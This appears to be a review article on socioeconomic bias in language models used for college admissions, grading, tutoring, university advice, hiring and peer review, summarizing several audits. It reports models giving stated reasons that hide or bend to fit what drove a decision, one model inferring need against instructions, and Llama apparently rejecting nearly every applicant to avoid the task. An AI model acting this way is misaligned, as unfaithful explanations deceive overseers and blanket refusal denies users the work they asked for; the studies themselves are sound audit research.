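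Whether a sign of advantage predicts success also depends on how success is measured. Among students who attended Ivy-Plus colleges, those from families in the top 1% by income were more likely to reach the top 1% themselves. A screener trained to predict earnings could therefore learn to prefer rich applicants. But the students' chances of attending an elite graduate school or working at a prestigious firm did not vary with their parents' income. The researchers attribute the difference in earnings at least partly to career choice, since students from richer families more often went into finance, consulting or technology and less often into health, education or government.

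### What an experiment must hold fixed

As with essays, researchers who test the effect of a fee waiver have to change only that field, because real applicants with and without waivers differ in too many other ways. Using many different applications helps, because a waiver may look odd in one that mentions rowing and trips to Switzerland. Running each application several times also helps, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

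In the audit of four language models, as in any test of this kind, the direction of the change is the easiest thing to observe. A lower rating with a waiver suggests a merit reading, but a higher one could be hardship credit or contextual reading. More changes to the file are needed to separate them:

| | Merit reading | Hardship credit | Contextual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fee waiver | Rating falls | Rating rises | Rating rises if the file contains achievements |
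| Add more scores and grades at the same level | Waiver matters less | No change | Little change |
| State what courses and help the student had | Waiver may matter less | No change | Waiver matters less |

The second row follows from Phelps's formula. If a waiver still lowers an applicant's rating as much after five consistent test results as after one, the screener is not following the formula. In the third row, the waiver was a proxy for facts about opportunity, so a contextual reader who has those facts no longer needs it.

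Comparing a waiver's effect on strong and weak applicants would be simpler, but the result can mislead. A flat bonus of 30 points changes many decisions close to the cutoff and none far from it. An experimenter who records only decisions could mistake this pattern for a response to achievement, so ratings are more useful. It also helps to ask the screener separately for a predicted grade average and a decision. If a waiver lowers an applicant's predicted grades but raises the chance of admission, the screener is basing its decision on more than predicted grades.

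A changed decision shows that the field had an effect, but whether that effect is an error depends on what the college wants the screener to do. If the college has told it to ignore fee waivers, any effect they have is an error. If the college wants a forecast of first-year grades, a small penalty could be accurate. Taken at face value, the Ivy-Plus figures would justify treating a first-generation applicant's 1400 like another student's 1335, but not like a 1200. If the college wants scores read in context, as Dartmouth apparently does, the screener makes a mistake when it gives both versions of the file the same rating.

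## How language models judged applicants in a simulated admissions office

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, asked four language models to act as admissions officers and judge 30,000 invented applicants. Along with grades, a test score and activities, each application listed four signs of family income: fee-waiver eligibility, first-generation status, ZIP code and type of high school. The study can therefore compare all four under the same conditions. The models clearly favored first-generation applicants and those eligible for fee waivers, but ZIP code and school type made little difference.

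### Building 30,000 applicants

Privacy rules make real applications hard to get, so the researchers generated theirs from published statistics, mostly from Common App and the College Board. They started with income. Each applicant got a random fifth of the US household income distribution and then a dollar income within that fifth's range for 2022. The other facts followed from income, with random noise added:

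- SAT scores had a target correlation with income of about 0.4, and high school grade averages one of about 0.15.
- Private schooling, activities, leadership roles and awards were more common in the higher fifths, at rates taken from the study of Common App activity lists by Park and colleagues.
- Fee-waiver eligibility followed the income limits for school meals, with some answers flipped at random to imitate reporting errors.
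- First-generation status was more likely in the lower fifths.
- Half the time, the ZIP code came from an area in the same income fifth as the applicant. Otherwise it came from one of the other fifths.

The finished pool came close to the targets, with correlations of 0.37 for the SAT and 0.13 for grades. Of the four fields, first-generation status had the strongest correlation with income fifth (−0.36), followed by ZIP code income (0.33), the fee waiver (−0.26) and private school (0.16).

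The pool is much less realistic in how the fields overlap. Fee waivers and first-generation status have a correlation of only 0.11, compared with about 0.47 among real Common App applicants in 2022. The published rates imply that about 48% of the invented first-generation applicants had a waiver, compared with 36% of the others. Among real applicants, the figures were about 60% and 15%. The researchers also gave waivers to 41% of applicants, above the 26% in their Common App source, to make sure the pool had enough applicants with waivers.

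The weak overlap helps in measuring how a model responds to each field, because it produces many applicants with one mark and not the other. When a model judges one application at a time, its input doesn't include the rest of the pool, so whatever it associates with fee waiver eligibility comes from its training. But the overlap does affect totals, such as the share of admitted applicants who are poor, so totals from this pool are a bad forecast for a real college.

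### Sixty colleges and four models

The researchers picked 20 colleges from each of three tiers, without the colleges' participation. The highly selective colleges, which admit less than 15% of applicants, include Harvard and Caltech. The selective colleges (15% to 30%) include UNC-Chapel Hill, and the moderately selective ones (30% to 50%) include Stony Brook and North Carolina State.

Each prompt placed the model on the admissions committee of one of these colleges and included one application. The model had to answer only "admit" or "reject", using only the stated information and without inferring missing details. In one setting the prompt included the college's tier and the tier's range of acceptance rates, and in the other it included the college's exact rate. Each of the four models judged 10,000 applicants per college in each setting, for a total of 4.8 million decisions across the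 60 colleges.

The models were Gemma 2, Mistral v0.3, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, in versions with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All four date from 2024 and are free to download. Nghiem and colleagues had limited computing power, so they chose models that were small even by the standards of that year. Before the experiment, they checked that every model could give the range of SAT scores and tell a good grade average from a poor one.

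Knowing the scale did not make the models good at selecting. The table shows the share of applicants each admitted, first with only the tier's range and then with the exact acceptance rate:

| | Highly selective | Selective | Moderately selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 17.6%, then 3.6% | 31.7%, then 5.9% | 74.2%, then 33.3% |
| Mistral | 42.9%, then 41.4% | 63.1%, then 55.1% | 81.7%, then 77.1% |
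| Qwen | 11.0%, then 9.0% | 15.0%, then 20.1% | 39.1%, then 45.9% |
| Llama | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 0.1%, then 0.0% | 2.4%, then 0.5% |

Mistral admitted more than 40% of applicants to colleges that actually admit fewer than 15%. Llama rejected nearly everyone, which the researchers suggest may have been a cautious way of avoiding the task. It admitted too few applicants to analyze, so the main results come from the other three models. The models also had no limit on how many applicants they could admit, whereas a real admissions office has a limited number of places.

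### How much each field mattered

The researchers estimated each field's effect with a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of admission as a sum:

log odds = constant + *a* × ZIP-code income fifth + *b* × fee waiver + *c* × first-generation + *d* × public school + *p* × performance fifth + tier effect

Fee waiver, first-generation status and public school are each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *p* that best fit the decisions, and the odds ratio for a fee waiver is the exponential of *b*. The full version also allows for differences among colleges, three wordings of the request and three orders of the fields.

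"Performance" is an index of grades, SAT score, activities, leadership roles and awards, which the researchers divided into fifths. Grades and the SAT each count 3.5 times as much as leadership or awards, and the number of activities counts twice as much. These are the odds ratios:

| | Gemma, range | Gemma, exact rate | Mistral, range | Mistral, exact rate | Qwen, range | Qwen, exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
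| Fee waiver | 2.25 | 4.15 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.59 |
| First-generation | 1.89 | 3.12 | 5.75 | 5.97 | 10.30 | 6.96 |
| ZIP-code income, one fifth higher | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Public instead of private school | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Performance, one fifth higher | 2.73 | 2.79 | 2.94 | 2.72 | 2.45 | 2.85 |

The paper's text gives wider ranges than its results table for two of these rows. The text puts the fee-waiver ratio at 1.86 to 5.87 when the request omits the exact rate, and the performance ratio at 2.45 to 3.83. The highest values in the table are 2.25 and 2.94, respectively. The paper's chart of the same results matches the table, so the table is safer to rely on.

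All three models favored both household-level fields, but by very different amounts. With only the range given, first-generation status raised an applicant's odds as much as moving up about 0.6 performance fifths with Gemma, 1.6 with Mistral and 2.6 with Qwen. A first-generation applicant in the second-lowest performance fifth would therefore have had slightly better odds with Qwen than an otherwise identical applicant in the second-highest fifth whose parents had degrees.

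Mistral and Qwen also gave more weight to first-generation status than to a fee waiver, although first-generation status is often the poorer guide to present income. Qwen would give a far larger boost to the roofing company owner's child, who is first-generation but has no waiver, than it would give the out-of-work architects' son for his waiver. Gemma slightly favored the waiver. A college that switched from one of these models to another would change which disadvantaged applicants it favors, probably without noticing.

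### Why the ZIP-code and school results are weak

Applicants from richer ZIP codes and private schools did slightly better. Each step up from one fifth of ZIP codes by income to the next had an odds ratio of 1.03 to 1.08, which compounds to between 1.13 and 1.36 from the poorest fifth to the richest. The models seem to have treated affluence in the area-level fields as a weak sign of merit, while strongly favoring disadvantage in the household-level fields, but there are other explanations.

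The requests included ZIP codes but no incomes. A model can respond to the income of a ZIP code only if its training data taught it something about the place, and a small model may not associate 93449 with Pismo Beach, California, let alone with what people there earn. The small odds ratio may therefore be due more to this missing information than to income having little effect on the models' decisions. Stating the ZIP code's median income in the request could produce quite a different response.

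The control for performance is also imprecise, because applicants in the same performance fifth can have different records. In this pool, the ones from richer ZIP codes and private schools had somewhat higher SAT scores and more awards. If a model gives the SAT or awards more weight than the index does, some of that difference will show up as an effect of ZIP code or school type. This could account for much, perhaps all, of the apparent preference for private schools.

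The loose control for performance has the opposite effect on the estimates for household-level fields. First-generation applicants and those with waivers had slightly weaker records on average, so leftover differences in performance should make the preference for them look smaller than it was. The loose control is therefore unlikely to explain the large odds ratios.

The paper's confidence intervals are very narrow (for example, 5.7 to 5.8 for Mistral's ratio of 5.75), mostly because the number of requests was so large. Each invented applicant also applied to about 20 colleges, and the regression treats those decisions as if they were unrelated. This matters for a ratio of 1.03 but hardly for one of 5.75.

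### From odds to chances of admission

Ten times the odds is not ten times the chance. The effect of an odds ratio on an applicant's chances depends on where the applicant starts:

| Chance without the change | Richest instead of poorest fifth of ZIP codes (Gemma, 1.26) | Fee waiver (Gemma, 2.25) | First-generation (Qwen, 10.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 11% | 35% |
| 20% | 24% | 36% | 72% |
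| 50% | 56% | 69% | 91% |
| 80% | 83% | 90% | 98% |

An applicant with a 20% chance of admission has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by Gemma's odds ratio for the waiver gives 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.56, or a 36% chance. The gain in percentage points is largest for applicants with middling chances. Someone almost sure to get in can gain little, whatever the ratio.

The raw admission rates show the same preference. Nghiem and colleagues combined the four fields into an SES index and divided the applicants into fifths. Among the best-performing fifth of applicants to highly selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27% of those with the lowest SES and 6% of those with the highest when the request gave the exact acceptance rate. Qwen, given only the range, admitted 45% and 7%. It even admitted low-SES applicants from the second-lowest performance fifth more often (17%) than high-SES applicants from the top fifth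 (7%). That order reversed when the request gave the exact rate, with Qwen admitting 8% of the first group and 13% of the second.

These results rule out a merit reading of the fee waiver and first-generation status in these three models. They look more like hardship credit than contextual reading. The applications didn't include information about the courses a school offered or how much help the student had, so the models had little context for judging the record. Weak applicants also benefited. At moderately selective colleges, for example, Qwen admitted 21% of low-SES applicants in the bottom fifth for performance, compared with 1% of high-SES applicants in the same fifth.

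Real colleges say they give these facts much less weight. Of the 50 sampled colleges that published a rating for first-generation status, none called it very important, 6 called it important and 44 only considered it. Most of them rated grade averages very important. Nghiem and colleagues describe the models' preference as a stark contrast with real admissions, which they say often disfavor these groups. That may be true overall, but Dartmouth admitted less advantaged applicants at twice the rate of others with the same test scores, so some colleges differ from the models only in degree.

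### Asking the models for reasons

In a second experiment, the models had to explain each decision in up to five sentences before giving it. The researchers call the quick answers "System 1" and the explained ones "System 2," after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast and slow thinking. Because longer answers cost more, the researchers used a tenth of the original sample, or about 240,000 requests, and only the version with the tier's range.

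Llama changed the most. It went from rejecting nearly everyone to admitting 7% of applicants at highly selective colleges, 20% at selective ones and 41% at moderately selective ones, all within the real ranges. Qwen's admission rate at highly selective colleges rose from 11% to 23%. Gemma's and Mistral's rates fell by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Many individual decisions also reversed. Low-SES applicants had more reversals overall, especially from rejection to admission. In every model except Gemma, reversals from admission to rejection tended to be more common at higher SES. Any change to the request would probably reverse some decisions, so the difference between income groups is more informative than the total number of reversals.

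One first-generation student with a fee waiver applied to Amherst College with a grade average of 4.17 on a five-point scale, an SAT score of 1247 and only one activity. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen admitted this student, and all three mentioned first-generation status. Gemma wrote that this status and the fee waiver "suggest financial need," although its instructions were not to infer anything. Another applicant, who attended a private school, had a 3.73 average and an SAT score of 1139, and was not a first-generation student and had no fee waiver. Llama rejected that applicant partly for "a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values."

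### Whether reasoning strengthened the preference

The abstract of the paper, as Nghiem and colleagues published it in November 2025, states that giving reasons "amplifies" the models' tendency to favor low-SES applicants. A heading in the same paper states that reasoning "attenuates" the effects of SES. The odds ratios, before and after the request for reasons, are as follows:

| | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
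|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee waiver | 2.25 → 3.67 | 2.04 → 1.70 | 1.86 → 2.10 | 2.10 with reasons |
| First-generation | 1.89 → 1.38 | 5.75 → 3.54 | 10.30 → 7.22 | 3.38 with reasons |
| Performance, one fifth higher | 2.73 → 2.74 | 2.94 → 1.58 | 2.45 → 2.08 | 1.69 with reasons |
| Waiver and first-generation together, in performance fifths | 1.4 → 1.6 | 2.3 → 3.9 | 3.3 → 3.7 | 3.7 with reasons |

The ratio for first-generation status fell in all three models that can be compared. The fee-waiver ratio fell in Mistral but rose in the other two, so "attenuates" is a fair description of only the first-generation results.

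The abstract instead refers to models "explicitly invoking" disadvantage to make up for a weak record, which they could only do once they had to write explanations. The reversals also fit that description, since the applicants who moved from rejection to admission were more often poor. A model can mention disadvantage more and admit some poor applicants it had rejected, even while the odds ratio for a particular field gets smaller.

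The last row of the table gives another way to reconcile the two claims, by showing how many performance fifths an applicant with neither mark would have to climb to match the combined effect of both. For Mistral with reasons, the two marks multiply the odds by 1.70 × 3.54, or about 6, and each performance fifth multiplies them by 1.58, so matching the marks takes 3.9 fifths. On this measure, all three models weighted disadvantage more heavily relative to performance when they gave reasons.

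This happened in Mistral and Qwen because the effect of performance shrank as well. If asking for reasons made a model's decisions more erratic, all of its odds ratios would move toward 1, and every factor would appear to matter less than before. Dividing one effect by another largely removes that problem. The evidence for "amplifies" is therefore stronger than it appears from the falling first-generation ratios, though the change in Gemma and Qwen is modest.

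### Which fields the explanations cited

The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read 60,000 of the explanations and mark each field in each one as supporting admission, counting against it, mentioned but dismissed, or absent. As a check, two of the researchers labeled 200 explanations each, with an agreement of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Nearly all the explanations discussed academic results (98.8%) and extracurricular activities (99.2%). First-generation status came up in 66.8%, the fee waiver in 43.9%, the type of school in 10.6% and the ZIP code in 5.1%. The two household-level fields, first-generation status and the fee waiver, were also the ones with large effects on decisions.

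The explanations also treated the lack of hardship as a weakness. Figures in the paper imply that 84% of explanations for first-generation applicants counted that status in their favor, while 46% of explanations for other applicants counted its absence against them. For the fee waiver, the figures were 47% and 28%. Readers of the explanations could tell a bonus for one group from a penalty for the other, which an odds ratio can't show. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the models often misapply holistic review by marking down strong applicants who show no sign of adversity.

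GPT-4o-mini also labeled explanations that used disadvantage to justify admission despite a weak record. It applied this label to the explanations for 82% of the applicants Qwen admitted from the lowest performance fifth and 37% of those it admitted from the highest, as expected if disadvantage makes up for weak results. But it also applied the label to 59% of the top-fifth applicants Llama admitted, most of whom had little to make up for, and to about a fifth of those Llama rejected. GPT-4o-mini probably also labeled many explanations that simply mentioned disadvantage approvingly.

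### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model's explanation is more text from the same system and may not describe what produced the decision. For example, a model might mention first-generation status in most explanations because people who write about admissions often mention it. Nghiem and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the explanations reveal how the model works. They treat the explanations as text that should be checked because users will read it.

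*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the reasons models gave included what influenced their decisions. It covered seven newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers used invented loan applications, résumés and 1,500 invented university applications with personal statements. A language model wrote two versions of each file, one with more of some feature and one with less. The researchers counted a feature as a hidden influence if it had a statistically reliable effect on decisions and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

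In the admissions task, four of the seven models favored applicants whose names or files suggested a racial or ethnic minority, and three favored women, with effects of 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. The models usually didn't state these preferences. A loan example shows how a model's reasons can change to fit its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 considered two versions of an application with the same finances but different religious affiliations. It described the applicant's debts as too large to overcome in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across all the loan applications, the approval rate was 3.7 points higher for members of minority religions, and only 12.4% of the explanations for changed decisions cited religion.

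The hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues list for admissions do not include fee waivers, parents' education or family income. First-generation status in the earlier audit would probably not have met their definition either, because the four models cited it so often. School type is a better candidate for a hidden influence. When Gemma gave reasons, its odds ratio for a public school fell to 0.72, yet only about one in ten of the four models' explanations mentioned the school. The loose control for performance may explain some of that ratio, and a test that changed only the school would show how much.

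Models also differ in how much their explanations reveal. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden influences in the admissions task, mainly because its reasoning discussed most of the features, including what an applicant's name suggested about race. An office that judged models by their explanations might well prefer a model that had the same influences but didn't mention them.

### An audit in two stages

Nghiem and colleagues turned their procedure into a general method that they call DPAF, for dual-process audit framework. It has four steps:

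1. Decide which task, model and sensitive fields to test, and how to measure fairness.
2. Collect decisions without reasons, trying several wordings of the request.
3. Collect decisions with reasons for the same cases, and label which facts the reasons cite.
4. Compare the two sets of decisions, looking at reversals, the effect of each field and what the explanations cite.

Llama's results are a good reason to test a model both with and without asking it to explain its decisions. An auditor who asked only for decisions would have concluded that the model was useless, while one who asked only for explained decisions would have found admission rates that looked sensible. A college should at least test its tool in the form its staff will use, since asking for a summary with a recommendation may produce different decisions than asking for a one-word answer.

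The method doesn't require changing one field at a time, and the paper's experiment relied on a regression across different applicants. That would be a serious weakness with real files. Adding paired versions of the same file to steps 2 and 3, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, would show whether a field changed the decision and whether the explanation cited it as a reason.

### Other tasks, newer models and real files

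The preference for disadvantaged applicants may depend on the task. In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write short programs to score college applicants. The request listed attributes the program could use, including the parents' income and degrees, and covered 320 majors. Most of the models favored high-income families and parents with PhDs. The group included GPT-4o and small models from the same four model families used in the simulated admissions office.

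One possible reason for the opposite result is the wording. "Eligible for fee waiver" suggests hardship, whereas a model writing a program that assigns points to "high" and "low" income may give more to "high." The form of the task may also matter, since a model that writes a general rule isn't judging a particular student. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right. But AI agents now do much of their work by writing code, so a college that asked one to rank a spreadsheet of applicants could get the opposite of what the same model would produce by reading the applications one by one.

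Models can also favor one group in their predictions and another in their decisions. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), six models gave low-income students less ambitious recommendations than affluent ones, but treated first-generation students slightly better than average.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the simulated admissions office with models released in 2026 or with real college applications. One of the closest newer studies, *Need or Reputation?* (2026), had five models choose between requests from fictional academics. All five disadvantaged undergraduates, but some favored researchers from richer countries and others favored those from poorer ones. This is another reason not to assume that models are biased in the same direction, although the study concerns national income and academic rank, not family income.

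*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University used three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, to score about 1,200 real statements of purpose for a summer research program. The models scored six aspects of each statement from 0 to 3 and explained the scores. A coordinator used the results, but they did not directly determine who was selected. The researchers left a comparison of student groups for later. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment in a real admissions office at a selective college, with models trained on the college's past decisions, but its authors state that the findings don't show whether the predictions were fair.

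The lack of a replication is a large gap because the 2024 models are far weaker than those a college would buy now, and they were given only nine short facts, with no essay, recommendation letter or transcript. In a full file, a fee waiver would be one line among several pages, and the essay might already have made the family's circumstances clear. The waiver could then have less effect, or, if the essay described real hardship, disadvantage as a whole could have more. Nghiem and colleagues have published their code and fictional applicants, so anyone with access to a current model could at least rerun the original test.

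## School prestige and class cues in grading, hiring and college advice

The small models in the simulated admissions office favored applicants with signs of disadvantage. In most other tasks researchers have tried, language models treated people from richer backgrounds or more famous schools slightly better. Many of these experiments reuse the same piece of work or résumé and change only the description of the person.

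### Grading the same writing with a different writer

*Implicit bias in large language models* (2024), by Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac, tested ChatGPT 3.5 as a grader by giving it identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student. Delikoura, Fung and Hui's review of 70 studies, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), says the students were described as eighth graders who were Black or White, lower-class or upper-class, and at a public school or an elite private one. ChatGPT gave lower scores when the description mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming public school. The review calls the bias subtle and gives no effect sizes.

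The scores also depended on the order of requests within a conversation, as if the model were comparing each student with the previous ones. A teacher who pastes thirty essays into one chat may therefore get different grades than one who starts a new chat for each essay.

Passages scored higher when a description stated the student's race than when there was no description, but the increase was about the same for Black and White students. Scores differed by race only when the description implied race without stating it. A student's school can also imply race, so the lower scores for public school students may reflect race as well as class.

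Newer research on feedback has mostly tested other labels. A Stanford team had four models comment on 600 middle school essays, then resubmitted each essay 12 times with details such as the writer's race, gender or motivation. According to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*, all four models praised essays more when the writer was described as Black. Education Week (2026) lists language, disability and achievement level among the other details that changed the feedback, but not family income. The extra praise may not help students, since those who hear only praise don't learn what to fix.

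### Simpler explanations for poorer students

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B, when tutoring, would use a student's background to judge what the student could follow. They wrote profiles of 100 American and 100 Indian students, which combined income, college, gender, disability and other facts but included no grades or test results. In one task, the model chose which of five solved problems of different difficulty best suited the student. In the other, it explained a problem to the student, and the researchers used readability formulas to estimate the school grade needed to read the explanation.

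All four models gave low-income students easier material in both countries. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of problems from India's engineering entrance exam had an average reading level of grade 11.23 for high-income American profiles and 10.62 for low-income ones.

The researchers also report the gaps as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual values. In that example, d is 0.30. If reading levels follow a bell curve, a random high-income profile would get a harder explanation than a random low-income one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The income gaps ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, and the largest corresponds to about 72%.

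College prestige had a similar effect. Community college students got simpler explanations than Ivy League students (d = 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.46 for Qwen). An American student's type of school (public, private or charter) mostly made no statistically reliable difference, and neither did race. Attending a public school is a weak sign of income, and these profiles already stated the income.

Several disadvantages together had a larger effect than any one alone. The gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grade levels.

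Readability formulas count features such as long words and long sentences, so they measure the prose more than the mathematics. Plain prose may be better for everyone, but a simpler explanation can leave a student worse off if it takes space from the calculation. In one published pair of answers to the same circuit problem, written under the same length limit, the answer for a rich student at an elite college went straight to the calculation, while the answer for a poor, disabled rural student spent much of its space on what a lamp and a capacitor do.

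The experiment didn't measure whether anyone learned less. It also gave the models only the student's background to adapt to. A real tutoring program would usually have the student's earlier answers too, which might shrink the effect of income.

### University recommendations by class

In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, to recommend master's programs. In each request, a fictional student stated a gender, one of 40 nationalities and a high-class, moderate-class or low-class financial background, then asked for three universities with "a good chance of acceptance." The researchers sent each version of the request ten times to each model.

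They scored each university by its place in the QS world rankings, from 1 for the top university down to 0 for any ranked below 1,200th or not at all. These are the average scores:

| | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

If unranked universities are counted as 1,200th, the universities Mistral recommended had an average rank of about 44 for high-class students and 513 for low-class students. Llama's averages were about 116 and 249.

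Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping," because a poor student with excellent grades might win a scholarship at a university the model never suggests. But the basic request included no grades, and it is sensible to consider a student's finances when recommending a degree abroad. The models may have treated poverty as a sign of a weaker academic record, or they may have favored cheaper options.

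Another score in the paper gives some support to the second explanation. The score falls with the distance between the student's country and the university's, and by design it falls much faster for low-class students. Low-class students still scored slightly higher than high-class students in all three models, so the universities recommended to them must have been closer to home, where studying usually costs less. A request that mentioned both excellent grades and a full scholarship would better distinguish between the two explanations.

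### Google results by ZIP code

Students also get college advice from search engines, which can use a student's location even if the student says nothing about class. In the Washington Monthly article *How Online Algorithms Rig the College Search Process*, Powers (2026) describes research by Lincoln Quillian and Carson Phillips of Northwestern University, who collected Google results for college searches from ZIP codes across the country. Powers reports that, on average, searches from lower-income ZIP codes returned lower-quality colleges.

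Manno (2026), in *Manno for Daita K12*, adds that the colleges shown in poorer areas had lower graduation rates, more loan defaults and weaker earnings. Affluent students were up to three times as likely to see colleges with strong records.

This ZIP-code effect is much clearer than the one in the simulated admissions office, but Google could produce it without estimating anyone's income. Search engines favor nearby results, and poor areas may have fewer strong colleges nearby. For-profit colleges may also aim their advertising at poorer areas.

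### Famous colleges on a résumé

Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, changed the names and colleges on real résumés and had 12 models rate each résumé's fit for a job from 1 to 10. They used 400 job-résumé pairs in 40 occupations. The colleges were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), women's colleges, and lesser-known universities such as Eastern Michigan.

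The applicant's college affected ratings more often than race or gender did. This effect became rarer in most newer models, but with Llama it rose from 20% of occupations in Llama 3 to 40% in Llama 3.1.

Those percentages measure how often an effect appeared, not how large it was. The paper's table of effect sizes shows differences of at most 0.034 points on the ten-point scale for Llama 3.1, and 0.01 or less for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. The statistical method sets very small effects to zero, so a zero in the table doesn't prove that the college had no influence.

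The same table compares Ivy League graduates only with graduates of HBCUs and women's colleges. A degree from an HBCU is a sign of race as well as class, and the women's colleges include Wellesley and Smith, which are selective and expensive. The table omits the comparison that matters most for a study of family income, between Harvard and Eastern Michigan.

The request also told the models to consider "educational background." A model that gave Harvard a little extra credit was arguably following instructions.

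### A hiring committee made of models

In *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues tested newer models in a more elaborate setting. Copies of one model played a recruiter, a technical lead and a colleague, who screened each candidate and passed some on to a second committee of three senior managers. The researchers ran the committees with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash, mainly for jobs as a Java developer or a human resources manager. They kept the experience and skills in real CVs the same and varied other details, including the university's tier, the city's tier and hobbies that suggest a social class.

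Hiring rates for graduates of top-tier and bottom-tier universities differed by only one or two percentage points. The committees' combined scores differed more consistently, with top-tier graduates 0.14 to 0.32 points ahead in all three models.

The small gap in hiring may reflect how easy it was to get the job. In a later part of the study, the unmodified committees hired 92.5% of candidates. When almost everyone is hired, a slightly lower score rarely changes the result. The same difference in scores could matter much more if an employer had one vacancy and two hundred applicants, because many candidates would have similar scores near the top.

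City and hobbies are harder to assess because the paper's main results combine them with university tier in an index of unequal treatment. The index doesn't show how much a hobby alone mattered. It was higher for the committees' scores, arguments and other intermediate steps than for their final results, but it averages the two largest differences found in each category, which tends to exaggerate small differences.

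The researchers also tried to correct the committees with written instructions. A general reminder to avoid bias did not reduce the overall measure of unequal treatment. Specific instructions, such as keeping signs of background separate from evidence of qualifications, reduced it by 72%. But that figure also covers career gaps and national identity, and reliance on signs like university and city was the hardest to change.

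### The same paper from Harvard and from Bridgewater State

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini act as journal editor and peer reviewer for ten papers that a leading journal had already published. They replaced each paper's real authors with invented ones at Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus. Using 40 names and many repetitions, they collected 402,500 responses.

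The editor gave papers from the two lesser-known universities quality scores about 1% lower, and the reviewer gave them scores 0.6% lower. Both gaps are less than one point for a paper that would otherwise score 80 out of 100. The reviewer also recommended rejecting these papers 0.5 percentage points more often. There was no reliable difference in how often the editor rejected papers without review.

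The author's race and gender had even smaller average effects. But the rejection penalty for being at a lesser-known university rather than a famous one was 1.6 points larger for women than for men.

The effects might be larger on weaker papers, because these ten were good enough for a top journal and few came close to rejection. But the test used only two universities on each side, so the result may partly reflect what the model associates with those four names.

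The paper also reports that naming an author reduced rejections by a quarter compared with anonymous review, but this difference could easily be chance. The reviewer saw only 500 anonymous submissions and rejected 41 of them (8.2%), about eight more than it would have at the overall rejection rate of 6.7%.

### What the invented CVs show

Howell and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent 8,000 CVs for the same names, universities and fields. Their regressions imply that the model gave scholars at the lesser-known universities about 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer citations than scholars at Harvard and Stanford. The lesser-known universities' scholars also had about one twenty-sixth the odds of tenure, a permanent academic post.

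Researchers at famous universities do publish more on average, so part of the pattern is realistic. But the tenure result conflicts with US data cited in the study, which show that tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model seems to have learned to associate famous universities with good outcomes in general, including some that are not more common there.

The gender results are a reason to doubt that this association caused the lower paper scores. In the invented CVs, 55% of men and 31% of women had tenure, yet the reviews of papers showed almost no overall difference by gender. A model can therefore associate a group with less success and still give its members nearly the same scores. The CVs and reviews also came from different models.

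### Is a university's name evidence of skill?

An employer who knows an applicant only from a short résumé can learn something from the name of the applicant's university. Selective universities choose students with high grades and test scores, and some may also teach better, so their graduates could be more skilled on average, even if many graduates of other universities are just as good.

Under Phelps's formula, the name should count for less when the employer has better evidence about the individual, so it should matter less for someone with ten years of relevant work than for a new graduate. Neither hiring experiment tested this.

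Howell and colleagues argue that their reviewer could learn nothing from prestige because the papers were identical. The papers' actual quality was indeed the same, but a reviewer can't see everything that determines quality, such as how carefully somebody ran the experiment, and might rationally use the author's university to guess at the rest, even when the text is identical. The stronger objection to using prestige is that the purpose of review is to judge the submitted paper, not the average paper from Harvard.

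A university's name is also a sign of family income. Chetty and colleagues found that the most selective private colleges favored applicants from the richest 1% of families over middle-class applicants with the same test scores. An employer who favors graduates of those colleges passes on some of that advantage. A poor student who follows a model's advice to choose a less famous university could be at a disadvantage again when a model screens their résumé.

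### Why the direction may depend on the task

The table compares the direction of the main effects and the newest model in each experiment.

| Task | Sign of background | Who was favored | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit applicants | Fee waiver, first-generation | Disadvantaged applicants | Llama 3.1 (2024) |
| Grade writing | Class, type of school | Richer students | ChatGPT 3.5 (2022) |
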